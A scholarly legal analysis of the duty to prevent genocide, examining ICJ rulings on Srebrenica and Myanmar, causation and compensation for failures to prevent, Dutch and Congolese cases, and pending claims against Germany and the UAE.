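Judge Tomka, who also voted against the finding, objected on the facts. He argued that the Serbian authorities "could not have prevented the terrible massacres in Srebrenica", given the Yugoslav tribunal's findings on how the massacres came about. If he meant that Serbia's efforts would have failed, the Court considered that irrelevant. His objection would succeed if he meant that Serbia had no available measure that might have helped, because the Court required only measures within a state's power. But that claim is difficult to accept, given the evidence that Milošević had restrained Mladić in 1993.

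A broader worry is that the test places open-ended duties on powerful states. A country with worldwide trade, aid and alliances has some influence over almost every conflict, so it might have to act in all of them. Any other party to the Convention, which had 153 parties in 2025, could hold it responsible for failing to act. Gattini recalls that in 1993 Bosnia seriously considered suing the United Kingdom and other states for not preventing genocide there.

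The duty applies only to genocide and requires action only when the risk is serious. It covers only means that are lawful and reasonably available, and a state is responsible only if it manifestly fails to use them. The relevant influence is over particular people, so a state's overall wealth or military strength is a poor guide to what it must do. Powerful states will still carry more of the burden than weak ones, but this is hard to call unfair when each state's duty is to use the means it has.

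Because influence brings duties, the test might also give states a reason to avoid or cut ties with dangerous groups. A government is free to cut ties before any serious risk appears, but after that, doing so is one of the measures on which it is judged. Ending military aid may be the strongest pressure it can apply, but closing its embassy and recalling the only diplomats the commanders listen to could lose the influence that the duty required it to use.

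## When the duty begins and when it is broken

The International Court of Justice distinguished between when the duty to prevent genocide begins and when a state breaks it in paragraph 431 of its 2007 judgment. The duty begins as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state breaks it only if genocide, or one of the related crimes in Article III of the Convention, then takes place. Until that happens, a government can ignore the duty completely and bear no legal responsibility.

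The Court thought it obvious that the duty begins before the genocide does. Anything else would be "absurd", because the whole point of the duty is to prevent genocide. The rule about breach is more controversial, and the Court may have moved away from it in November 2026, when it held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya.

### Knowing, and having reason to know

A government has actual knowledge of a risk when its officials have the relevant information. It has constructive knowledge when it should normally have had that information. If only actual knowledge counted, a government could avoid responsibility by telling its intelligence services not to look.

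The word "normally" suggests a comparison with what a reasonably well-run government in the same position would have found out. The Court did not say how much a state must investigate. A state with military advisers inside a foreign army should presumably learn more about that army's plans than a state that relies on news reports. Close ties to an armed group may therefore make the duty begin earlier as well as increase what the state must do.

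The risk must be a risk of genocide, so a general fear of atrocities is not quite enough. The state must have some reason to think that the potential killers might want to destroy a protected group. Reasonable suspicion is sufficient, since the Court referred to people "reasonably suspected" of having specific intent.

The Court did not express "serious risk" as a probability. It said only that a state can break the duty even if it had "no certainty" that genocide was imminent or under way. The state also does not have to foresee how bad things will get. The Court accepted that Belgrade could not have predicted the scale of the Srebrenica killings with certainty, but thought Belgrade could at least have guessed it.

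### What Belgrade knew in July 1995

The complicity claim failed because nobody proved that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. Awareness of a serious risk was enough to trigger the duty to prevent, and the Court found that Belgrade was aware of that risk once the Bosnian Serb army (VRS) had decided to occupy the enclave.

The VRS decided to take the town before it fell on 11 July, but the intent to destroy the Muslim community formed only a day or two afterwards. Belgrade's duty to prevent genocide began before the killers had the intent that defines genocide, because an army about to capture a population it hates creates a risk, whatever its commanders have decided so far. A government therefore cannot dismiss a warning by saying, even correctly, that nobody is planning genocide yet.

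The Court singled out a report by the UN Secretary-General on the fall of Srebrenica to show what Belgrade knew. The report describes Carl Bildt's meeting with Milošević on 14 July. Bildt raised the issue of the prisoners and asked for the UN refugee agency to have immediate access to the people of Srebrenica.

The visit is good evidence that Milošević received a specific warning about the prisoners. It came after the killing had begun, so it cannot prove what Belgrade knew when the VRS decided to take the town. But it does show that Belgrade had reason to act while many of the prisoners may still have been alive, and the duty to prevent continues after a genocide has begun.

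General Wesley Clark's testimony is weaker evidence, but it concerns what Milošević knew before the massacre. Clark testified at Milošević's trial before the Yugoslav tribunal in December 2003. He said that during the 1995 negotiations for the Dayton peace agreement, Milošević spoke of having warned Mladić "not to do this". Clark concluded that Milošević had known in advance of "a military operation combined with a massacre".

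Milošević denied Clark's account, but the trial judges relied on it in June 2004 when they rejected a motion to acquit him halfway through the trial. At that stage judges ask only whether the evidence could support a conviction, and Milošević died in 2006 before they reached a verdict. The remark was also convenient for Milošević, because it placed all the blame on Mladić.

It is also unclear what "this" meant. Milošević may have warned Mladić against killing the prisoners or against taking the town. Either way, he foresaw something bad enough to warn against, though a massacre is not necessarily a genocide. The Court addressed that difference in one sentence, saying that Milošević's remarks to Mladić showed he knew of dangers that "could suggest intent to commit genocide" if nobody brought them under control.

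The Court based this finding partly on Clark's account, but also on Milošević's awareness of the local hatred and on widespread international concern about what was likely to happen at Srebrenica. Judges who know that a massacre followed may overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand, but most of this evidence reflects what people knew or feared at the time.

The Court concluded that the serious risk "must have been clear" to the government in Belgrade. This reads as a finding of actual knowledge, inferred from the circumstances. The judges did not have to decide what a less well-informed government should have discovered, so the judgment gives a distant state little guidance on how much it must do to discover such a risk.

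### Why breach depends on the event

The Court took its rule on breach from Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility. Under that provision, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues.

Because of this rule, the Court did not assess whether Serbia had tried to prevent genocide during the more than two years between the first interim order and Srebrenica. The Court had itself pointed to a grave risk of genocide in Bosnia in April 1993, when Serbia's links with the Bosnian Serbs were closer than they were in July 1995. But the judges found no proven genocide before Srebrenica. Even their finding that Serbia had disobeyed the interim orders concerned only Srebrenica.

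Suppose two governments each arm a militia in a neighbouring country. In March each receives a credible report that its militia may try to wipe out a local minority. Both file the report away and keep sending weapons. In April the first militia carries out a genocide. The second is about to attack when a flood destroys the only road to the minority's villages, and the militia breaks up.

The governments behaved identically and both had a duty to act from March, but under paragraph 431 only the first has broken that duty. In the Court's words, the second "cannot be held responsible a posteriori", because the event it should have tried to prevent did not happen.

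The government whose militia killed nobody could still be responsible, because paragraph 431 also covers the other acts in Article III, which include conspiracy to commit genocide, direct and public incitement, and attempt. If the militia's commanders had agreed on a plan to destroy the minority before the flood, they may already have committed conspiracy, and the government could be responsible for failing to prevent it. It would avoid responsibility only if none of these crimes had yet been committed.

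Even if no genocide followed, the government could not lawfully ignore the report in March. Other states could demand that it act, and if the Court had jurisdiction, one of them could ask for an interim order. The Court made such orders against Serbia in 1993 and Myanmar in 2020, years before it decided whether anyone had committed genocide. The rule in paragraph 431 therefore determines only whether a government can be held responsible afterwards, and its duty to act at the time stays the same.

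### Should luck make the difference?

Because the duty to prevent is an obligation of conduct, a state cannot excuse inaction by proving that its efforts would have failed. It seems odd, then, that a state that made no effort should escape responsibility because no genocide happened to occur. Longobardo argues in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result* that the Court's positions conflict.

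Other scholars have also had doubts about this part of the judgment. According to Longobardo, Marko Milanović called it a "slight, if unavoidable, contradiction", Gattini saw conceptual difficulties in it, and Forlati considered the conclusion unreasonable. James Crawford, who led the International Law Commission's final work on state responsibility, supported the Court's conclusion, but Longobardo writes that Crawford had to deny that this was an obligation of diligent conduct to do so.

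Part of the confusion comes from a change in vocabulary. In the 1970s Roberto Ago, who then led the Commission's work, used "obligation of conduct" to mean a duty to take a particular course of action. An obligation of result required a state to achieve something but let it choose the means. He classed duties of prevention as obligations of result, because they required a state to ensure that an event did not happen. On that view, a state breaches a duty of prevention only if the event happens.

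The Commission later dropped Ago's distinction, but international courts kept its terms and gave them a different meaning, drawn from continental European legal traditions. The Court used this modern, best-efforts meaning in paragraph 430, but the rule about breach it used in paragraph 431 fits Ago's scheme better.

One defence of the Court is that Article 14(3) is a separate, general rule about when responsibility arises. On this reading, Article I sets how hard a state must try, and under Article 14(3) nobody can hold the state responsible until the event occurs. The Commission's commentary on Article 14(3) describes duties of prevention as usually best-efforts duties, so the Commission evidently saw no conflict between such duties and the rule.

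Longobardo doubts that this rule is part of customary law, because it conflicts with the idea that best-efforts duties are judged by effort. He adds that it could introduce a third element of a wrongful act, when Article 2 of the Commission's articles lists only two: conduct attributable to the state and a breach of an international obligation. The second point is not very persuasive, since the event could be part of what makes the conduct a breach.

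Domestic law suggests that the Court's rule is at least coherent. A pedestrian who sues a careless driver for compensation must generally show an injury, even though the court judges the driver by how carefully they drove. The police can prosecute someone for dangerous driving even if nobody was hurt. Both rules judge conduct but only the first requires harm, so calling the duty in Article I an obligation of conduct doesn't settle whether a state breaches it only if genocide occurs.

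The Convention's purpose supports holding a state responsible for failing to prevent genocide even if none occurs. Governments decide whether to act before they know what will happen, and a rule that excuses them when no genocide follows encourages them to risk other people's lives. The Court's requirement that genocide occur also has practical reasons behind it. It is hard to prove how serious a danger was when nothing came of it, and states could use such claims to harass their rivals. A court could address much of this by requiring strong evidence of the risk and a manifest failure to act, so the argument from purpose seems stronger to me.

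Few states have ever complained about a failure to prevent a genocide that did not happen. Longobardo attributes this to states having more reason to sue after a genocide, and denies that the law requires one before they can sue. He thinks a court could find that a state manifestly failed to act even if no genocide followed. The scarcity of such complaints does little to confirm his view, because we would expect it whether or not the law required a genocide.

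### The finding against Myanmar

The Gambia sued Myanmar on 11 November 2019 on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The case concerned the "clearance operations" of 2017, in which Myanmar's security forces attacked the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, in northern Rakhine State. On 19 November 2026 the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for committing one.

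*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an online guide keyed to the paragraphs of the judgment, reports that the Court found the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths in the operations. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, and the attackers wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice considered the duty to prevent genocide in paragraphs 471 to 488, after reaching its conclusion on Myanmar's own genocide. Under the Court's 2007 approach, asking whether Myanmar had also failed to prevent genocide might seem unnecessary because the soldiers belonged to its own forces, but civilians had also joined the attacks on the Rohingya.

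According to the guide, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar broke this duty by doing nothing to hold back the civilians. In *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of crimes there, similarly describes a failure to prevent and punish genocide by individuals acting alongside the security forces.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *With Genocide Ruling, Justice Finally Descends Upon Myanmar and the Rohingya* (2026), security forces and Buddhist villagers together killed ten Rohingya men in Inn Din, one of the villages the Court examined.

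The test of knowledge appears to be the one from 2007. Amos (2026), in *The Court Finally Said the Word*, reports that the judges thought Myanmar knew, or ought to have known, of a serious risk and took no preventive action. Myanmar's capacity to influence the civilians can hardly have been in doubt, since they were on its territory and its soldiers were beside them. That makes the case much easier than one about a state trying to restrain an armed group abroad.

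The Court also held, by fourteen votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. A state can thus be responsible for failing to restrain people it did not incite in this legal sense.

### Is a serious risk now enough?

According to *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026), the Court recognised that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. This could mean that failing to act on a serious risk is a breach whether or not genocide follows, or that the breach dates from the failure to act but exists only if genocide eventually occurs.

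The first meaning is more natural and would clearly depart from paragraph 431. Under it, the government saved by the flood would be responsible. The second would change only when the breach begins. Pavlopoulos's description does not establish which rule the Court adopted, so it would be premature to treat paragraph 431 as overruled.

The table compares the 2007 rule with the broader of the two possibilities. In each case a state knows of a serious risk and has means of influence.

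| What the state does | What follows | Under paragraph 431 | If serious risk alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Genocide | Breach | Breach |
| Nothing | A conspiracy to commit genocide, but no killing | Breach | Breach |
| Nothing | None of the acts in Article III | No breach | Breach |
| Everything reasonably available | Genocide | No breach | No breach |

Even if the Court adopted the broader rule, it probably did not need it to decide the case. The judges had already found that genocide took place in northern Rakhine. The IIMM's summary also attributes genocide to the individuals who acted alongside the security forces. If that reflects the Court's reasoning, the condition in paragraph 431 was met, and Myanmar would have lost under the old rule too.

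The judges would have needed the broader rule to reach their result only if they left open whether the civilians committed genocide and also thought that genocide by the soldiers was not the relevant event, which seems unlikely. The Court's decisions formally bind only the parties to each case, but the Court usually follows its earlier reasoning. Future judges could more easily set aside a statement that made no difference to the result.

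*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, identifies the proof of genocidal intent as the main issue dividing the judges. The guide reports that six judges signed a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable alternative explanation for the forces' conduct.

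None of these accounts reports whether the dissenters thought a state could breach the duty if no genocide occurred, but the votes provide some evidence. If a serious risk were enough for a breach, a judge could doubt that genocide had occurred and still find that Myanmar had failed to prevent it. But the vote on prevention was nine to six, the same as the vote on genocide. If the same six judges were in the minority both times, they may have been applying paragraph 431. Or they may have thought that there was no serious risk of genocide, or that Myanmar had no means of restraining the civilians.

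Eleven judges found that Myanmar had failed in its duty to punish genocide, although only nine had found that it committed genocide. At least two judges therefore rejected the finding of genocide but still held Myanmar responsible under the Convention for failing to punish. If the six judges who dissented on prevention were the same six who dissented on genocide, no judge who rejected the finding of genocide found a breach of the duty to prevent.

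The difference between the two rules could matter a lot in later cases, because specific intent is hard to prove. Under paragraph 431, an applicant that cannot prove genocide or another Article III crime also loses its claim that the respondent failed to prevent one. If serious risk alone were enough, the applicant could still win that claim by proving that the respondent knew of the risk and did much less than it could have to prevent the crime.

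## Causation and reparation for a failure to prevent

Bosnia proved that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but Serbia paid no compensation. The International Court of Justice explained why in paragraphs 459 to 471 of its 2007 judgment, where it considered what harm Serbia's inaction had caused.

### Why Serbia paid nothing

The Court started from a rule its predecessor laid down in *Factory at Chorzów* in 1928. A state that breaks international law must, so far as possible, wipe out the consequences and restore the situation that would probably have existed otherwise. If it cannot do so, it must pay compensation. Bosnia accepted that restoration was impossible, so the dispute was about compensation.

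A state owes compensation only for damage that its own wrongful conduct caused. The Court therefore looked for a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between Serbia's inaction and the harm from the genocide. It would find that link only if it could conclude, with enough certainty, that the genocide "would in fact have been averted" had Serbia done what the law required. Serbia had significant means of influencing the Bosnian Serb leaders, but nobody had shown that those means would have been enough to prevent it.

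Bosnia instead received satisfaction, a remedy that acknowledges a wrong without compensating for it. The judgment declared that Serbia had broken its duty, and made a similar declaration about the Court's interim orders of 1993. Bosnia had asked for symbolic compensation for Serbia's disobedience to those orders, but the Court reasoned that, for purposes of reparation, the disobedience merged with the failure to prevent and punish genocide. The Court also declined to make Serbia guarantee that it would not repeat its breaches. Bosnia's lawyers had argued that recent events cast doubt on whether movements calling for genocide had disappeared from Serbia, but the judges did not think this was enough reason to require a guarantee.

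### How an omission can be a breach and cost nothing

Milošević could have telephoned Mladić and told him to spare the prisoners or lose his pay and ammunition. Belgrade knew of the danger, but it took neither this step nor any other. Under paragraph 430, this inaction was a breach because the call might have helped prevent the killing, however unlikely it was to work.

To award compensation, the Court had to consider what would have happened if Milošević had made the call. If Mladić would have killed the men anyway, Serbia's silence did not cause the losses. If the call had a one-in-ten chance of success, Serbia therefore breached its duty by not making it, because it might have helped, but does not owe compensation, because it probably would have failed.

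Uncertainty about Mladić's reaction also worked against Serbia on breach and against Bosnia on compensation. Serbia could not have escaped a finding of breach even by proving that he would have ignored the call. On compensation, Serbia had nothing to prove, because Bosnia's claim failed unless the evidence showed that he would have obeyed.

This makes compensation for a failure to prevent genocide hard to win in the cases the duty was meant to cover. A state that influences an armed group without controlling it can rarely be sure that the group will listen. If Belgrade had controlled the Bosnian Serb army so firmly that one order would have stopped the killing, Bosnia might have had a much stronger case for attributing the genocide to Serbia.

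### Is the reasoning contradictory?

Gattini calls the Court's reasoning self-defeating. He relies on a 1978 International Law Commission commentary, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event would not have happened without its conduct. On that view, a court that finds no causal link cannot find a breach. The Court could have avoided the problem by holding that a state can breach the duty even if no genocide occurs, but it had rejected that position in paragraph 431. Milanović also saw a contradiction in this part of the judgment.

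The contradiction is less serious than Gattini suggests. Paragraph 431 requires genocide to occur but does not require the state's omission to have caused it. The 1978 commentary also dates from when the Commission treated prevention as an obligation of result, an approach it later abandoned. Gattini notes that German civil law separates the causal link that establishes liability from the link that fixes the damages, but he thinks the Court's requirement that genocide occur rules out this solution. It is not clear why, since a court can accept a possible contribution when deciding on breach and still require a proven one before awarding damages.

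Gattini's argument about concurrent causes, meaning several causes of the same loss, is stronger. Serbia's inaction may have been one such cause, and even if the genocide would have happened anyway, it might have happened differently. He objects that the Court asked about all the damage from the genocide, when it should have asked which part Serbia's omissions had caused. The judges set out to determine "whether, and to what extent" the injury resulted from Serbia's conduct, but they never reached the question of extent. The killing went on for days, so firm pressure from Belgrade might have saved some of the men even if it could not have saved them all.

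Gattini also points to *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which the Court held Albania liable for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. In its 2007 discussion of reparation, the Court cited that case only as a model for its declaration. The precedent gives Bosnia only limited help because causation was clearer in *Corfu Channel*. A captain who hears of a minefield ahead will almost certainly stop, so a warning from Albania would very probably have prevented the damage. Nobody could be as confident that pressure from Serbia would have stopped Mladić.

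International law did not require the Court to use such a strict test. According to Gattini, arbitrators have used several tests, including whether the damage was a natural and normal consequence of the wrong. Under one theory from German law, it is enough that a person's conduct increased the risk that others would break the rule, and Serbia's inaction would probably meet that standard. Jurists also disagree about how much a state should pay for a loss with several causes. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who earlier led the Commission's work on state responsibility, wanted to reduce each state's liability in proportion, while James Crawford read *Corfu Channel* as allowing no reduction.

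The best defence of the outcome comes from Bosnia's own pleadings. Its counsel Alain Pellet told the Court that the injury from a failure to prevent and punish genocide did not lend itself to "pecuniary appraisal", and that a declaration was the most natural remedy. Bosnia sought compensation only for the acts listed in Article III of the Convention, above all genocide itself, and failed to prove that Serbia was responsible for any of them. Gattini observes that another critic, Tomuschat, overlooked this when he attacked the Court for awarding nothing for moral injury.

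Full compensation would also have made Serbia pay as if it had committed the genocide, when the Court had just found that it was not even an accomplice. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) reports that the Court in 2026 ordered Myanmar to make restitution or, where that is impossible, pay compensation, but Myanmar had committed genocide itself. If the judges in 2007 could award only full compensation or none, awarding none was the better choice.

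The Court had other options. Bosnia had expressly asked for a symbolic sum for Serbia's disobedience to the interim orders, which does not depend on proof that obedience would have saved anyone. The Court refused by merging this claim with one for which it had already ruled out compensation, which is the weakest step in these paragraphs of the judgment. Gattini suggests that Serbia could also have paid for therapy for survivors, documentation centres or commemoration of the victims. He cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which in 2006 ordered Venezuela to hold a public ceremony of atonement at a detention centre where 37 inmates had died in extrajudicial killings.

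### The Netherlands and a 10 per cent chance

Relatives of the Srebrenica victims also sued the Netherlands, whose Dutchbat battalion had guarded the enclave for the UN. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) decided the case under Dutch tort law. It held that the claimants could not rely directly on Article I of the Genocide Convention because the article is too general to apply in a dispute between individuals and the state. The ruling therefore offers a different approach to causation but does not interpret the duty to prevent.

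The Dutch state's liability was limited to about 350 men who were inside the Dutch compound at Potočari late on 13 July 1995, among some 5,000 refugees. The Bosnian Serbs did not know the men were there, according to the court's press summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019). By then Dutchbat knew that men whom the Bosnian Serbs separated from their families faced a real risk of abuse and execution. It still evacuated the 350 with everyone else, without offering them the choice to stay. The judges held this wrongful because it deprived the men of a chance to escape.

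In *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017), The Hague Court of Appeal held the state liable for 30 per cent of the damage. It reasoned mainly that the Bosnian Serbs had so far left the peacekeepers in the compound alone, and that this seemed to be part of their strategy. Two years later, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands thought neither point was good evidence of how Mladić's forces would react to finding hundreds of hidden men. Those forces heavily outgunned the Dutch and could cut off their supplies. In May 1995 they had taken UN soldiers hostage to stop air strikes. But an open attack on UN troops might have caused international outrage, and the Bosnian Serbs might not have risked it. The judges put the men's chance of survival at 10 per cent, which they considered small but not negligible, and limited the state's liability to that share of the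 damage suffered by the men's surviving relatives.

The judgment did not order any payment. Dutch law did not allow the foundation that brought the case to claim money, and the individual claimants were not relatives of the 350 men. The relatives had to make their own claims.

The two courts worked from the same established facts, but one court's figure was three times the other's. *Fair Trial in Mothers of Srebrenica et al* (Ratniece, 2021), a study of the ruling, is subtitled "Guessing as a Form of Reasoning", which suits the percentage. The judges listed considerations on each side, but no calculation leads from them to 10 per cent instead of 5 or 15. The International Court also has to guess what the killers would have done, but it doesn't have to express the answer as a percentage.

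The Dutch Supreme Court took a different view of the men outside the compound. Dutchbat had led refugees there to the buses in groups, which made it easier for the Bosnian Serbs to pick out the men. The court found this was not wrongful, because the Bosnian Serbs would have carried on without Dutch help and the soldiers could at least keep women, children and elderly people from being trampled. It therefore counted futility in the Netherlands' favour when deciding whether the state had acted wrongfully, whereas the International Court of Justice considered futility only when deciding compensation. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the International Court does not require a state to take measures that could have no effect even when combined with those of other states.

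### Uganda and the burden of proof

The International Court considered causation again when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sought reparation from Uganda. Ugandan forces had operated unlawfully in Congo from August 1998 to June 2003 and had occupied the district of Ituri. In 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' abuses and for any lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others in Ituri, including rebel groups acting on their own account. Such a lack of vigilance is a failure to prevent, although the duty comes from the law of occupation and not from the Genocide Convention.

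In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), the ICJ again required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link, but added that the link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury. It also reversed the burden of proof for Ituri. A claimant normally has to prove the facts behind its claim, but as the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* explains, Uganda had to establish that its failure to meet its obligations had *not* caused a particular injury there.

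Bosnia's claim for compensation failed in 2007 because it was uncertain whether Serbia could have prevented the massacre. The Ituri rule puts the burden of proof on the state that failed to act, so Serbia would have had to prove that the massacre would have happened whatever it did. That would have been difficult, because there was evidence that Milošević had helped to restrain Mladić in 1993.

However, the Court based this rule on Uganda's position as an occupying power. An occupier has troops in the area and authority over it, while Serbia had influence over an army that made its own decisions in another country. The Court held that Uganda owed nothing for damage outside Ituri by rebel groups it did not control, and the Bosnian Serb army resembles those groups more closely than the armed groups in occupied Ituri. Uganda did owe reparation for damage caused by its unlawful support of armed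 groups. That holding does little to help a claim like Bosnia's, because the support was unlawful under the rules against the use of force and intervention, and in the Bosnian case the Court had jurisdiction only under the Genocide Convention.

Congo asked for more than $11.3 billion in compensation. The Court awarded $325 million, payable in five yearly instalments of $65 million, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. The total covers abuses by Uganda's own soldiers as well as its failures of vigilance, so it does not show what a failure to prevent is worth. Fietta's *ICJ Awards Democratic Republic of the Congo US$ 325 million* notes that the Court accepted a lower standard of proof and accounted for the resulting uncertainty in the amount. The Dutch discount is somewhat similar, but it was for doubt about whether action would have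 worked.

### What each rule does to a state's incentives

Suppose a massacre causes a loss of 100 units, and a state did nothing when it could have taken a measure with a 10 per cent chance of preventing the massacre. Under all-or-nothing causation, the state pays the full 100 only if a court is certain enough that the measure would have worked. A 10 per cent chance is far too low, so the state pays nothing. Under the loss-of-chance rule, it pays 10 per cent of the loss, or 10 units.

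The table shows what the state would pay at other probabilities. The thresholds are illustrative, because the International Court did not give a percentage for its "sufficient degree of certainty".

| Chance that action would have prevented the loss | All-or-nothing, court requires more than 50% | All-or-nothing, court requires at least 90% | Loss of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
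| 40% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 60% | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 95% | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Now suppose the state is still deciding whether to take the measure. The massacre will certainly happen unless someone prevents it, and the measure will cost the state 4 units in lost trade. If the state acts, it has met its duty and owes nothing even if the measure fails. With a 10 per cent chance of success, acting saves 10 units of loss on average, well above the 4 units it costs.

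A state that cared only about money would do nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, because inaction is free and acting costs 4. Under loss of chance, inaction costs 10, which equals the average loss the measure prevents. The state would therefore act, and would do so whenever the measure cost less than 10.

All-or-nothing causation can give the stronger incentive when success is likely. At a 60 per cent chance, a court that requires more than 50 per cent would order the state to pay 100 for doing nothing, compared with 60 under loss of chance. But states that have influence over killers without controlling them will often be near the top of the table, where the chance of success is too low for the all-or-nothing rule to give them a financial reason to act. They may still have other reasons, since few governments want a court to declare that they failed to prevent a genocide.

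Compensating for loss of chance may discourage some countries from sending peacekeepers, if they must pay for every small chance their troops fail to offer. The Netherlands was liable because its soldiers were in a position to offer some of the men at Srebrenica a chance of survival, while governments that had sent nobody there faced no such claim.

Neither rule works well when several states could prevent a genocide only by acting together. In the earlier example, five countries each supply a fifth of an army's fuel. Suppose the army can carry out a massacre unless all five stop. If none stops, all five have broken their duty. But none pays anything under either rule, because one country's refusal would have had no chance of preventing the massacre while the other four kept selling. To make them pay, a court would have to ask what would have happened if all five had stopped, and then divide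 the loss among them.

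## States that arm or fund others: court cases since 2007

Serbia is still the only state the International Court of Justice has held responsible for failing to prevent genocide by a force it supplied in another country. Since 2007, claimants have made similar accusations against Germany, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands and the United States. No court has yet decided, after a full hearing of the evidence, whether any of these states broke the duty to prevent genocide. The judges have mostly dealt with earlier questions, such as whether they may hear the claim.

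### Germany's arms exports to Israel

On 1 March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany before the International Court of Justice over its support for Israel in the Gaza war, which followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Nicaragua accused Germany of failing to prevent a genocide of the Palestinians, of aiding it, and of breaking the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect the victims of war. According to Nicaragua's figures, given in the court's *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), Germany licensed more than €326 million of military exports to Israel in 2023, over ten times the total for 2022. Germany had also suspended funding for work in Gaza by UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

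Nicaragua wanted an immediate order that Germany suspend its military aid, ensure that Israel did not use German weapons for serious violations, and resume funding UNRWA.

Germany told the Court that it had met its duty to prevent genocide by continuously using all reasonable means to exert its influence on Israel, and by sending humanitarian aid to Gaza. It added that it checked every export licence for a clear risk of genocide or grave war crimes, and that there was no evidence that its equipment had contributed to either. Unlike Milošević in 1995, it did not claim that the people it supplied would not listen. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether Germany has influence than about whether it may keep licensing weapons while using that influence through diplomacy.

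On 30 April 2024 the Court refused the interim measures by fifteen votes to one. It relied heavily on German figures showing that the value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Germany said that 98 per cent of licences granted since the war began covered equipment other than "war weapons", a category that includes tanks, combat aircraft and automatic weapons. Only four licences were for war weapons, though one covered 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons. The Court also observed that contributions to UNRWA were voluntary and that no new German payment had been due in the weeks after the suspension. It did not decide whether the duty to prevent genocide can ever oblige a state to give money to the people at risk.

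The only dissenter was Awn Al-Khasawneh, whom Nicaragua had appointed as its judge for this case. As the Court's Vice-President in 2007, he had voted to hold Serbia responsible for genocide itself.

The Court said that its refusal did not prejudge jurisdiction, admissibility or the merits. It also reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. It recalled the 2007 rule on preventing genocide, and stated that these obligations bound Germany "in its supply of arms to Israel". This passage connects the duty to prevent genocide with arms exports more directly than anything in the 2007 judgment. But the Court did not mention capacity to influence there, or suggest that Germany had to do more than a state that exports no arms.

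Nicaragua filed its full written case in July 2025. Germany responded in October with preliminary objections, which suspended the proceedings on the merits. Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a guide by an advocacy group, lists four. Germany argues that the two states had no established legal dispute when Nicaragua sued, that the Court has no jurisdiction over the claims about racial discrimination and apartheid, that some claims concern matters from before 2008, and that the Court cannot decide the case without Israel. The objection about dates relies on Germany's general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, which covers only later situations and facts. That limit should not affect the genocide claims, because Nicaragua also bases jurisdiction over those on Article IX of the Genocide Convention.

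The Court heard argument on the objections from 7 to 10 September 2026. Nicaragua's agent, Carlos José Argüello Gómez, told the judges that Germany had granted individual export licences worth about €1.15 billion between early April 2024 and the end of June 2026, almost €800 million of it in the first half of 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). He said that Germany had announced in August 2025 a halt to exports that Israel could use in Gaza, but had let through equipment it had already approved and resumed licensing in November.

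If these figures are right, the fall in exports that helped Germany in 2024 has reversed. But the totals do not show what the equipment was. In 2024 Germany was still considering a licence for a submarine, which would add a lot to the total but have little use in Gaza.

Argüello also pointed out that Germany buys arms from Israel. Its orders for the Arrow 3 missile defence system come to $6.6 billion, by his account the largest defence export contract in Israel's history. Such a large customer has influence too, but he quoted an Israeli diplomat as saying that such deals help to curb moves towards sanctions. A state may therefore find its influence harder to use as its links with the other side grow. Argüello also complained that Germany had repeatedly opposed European Union measures against Israel. The Dutch advisory committee CAVV expects states with little influence of their own to press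 bodies like the EU to act, so a large member that uses its vote to block action would be hard to defend if the risk of genocide was serious.

These are one party's assertions, and Germany rejects the accusation. Its agent, Julia Monar, said that German law leaves no room to disregard international law, according to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026).

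By early December 2026 the Court had not announced a ruling on the objections. An Associated Press report published by Naharnet, *Nicaragua tells top UN court Germany is violating international law* (2026), had forecast one before the end of the year. Talmon (2025), in *Nicaragua v. Germany*, predicted a ruling in the first half of 2027 and, if the case survives, a final judgment on the merits around 2030.

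### Sudan, the United Arab Emirates and the need for consent

The case with allegations closest to the facts of Bosnia v. Serbia never reached a hearing on the merits. On 5 March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates over the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. Sudan accused the RSF and allied militias of genocide against the Masalit, a non-Arab people of West Darfur. It claimed that the UAE was complicit in the genocide and had failed to prevent it, because the UAE supplied the RSF with weapons, money and political support. The UAE denied this. In January 2024 a UN panel of experts had said that reports of arms reaching the RSF from the UAE through Chad were credible.

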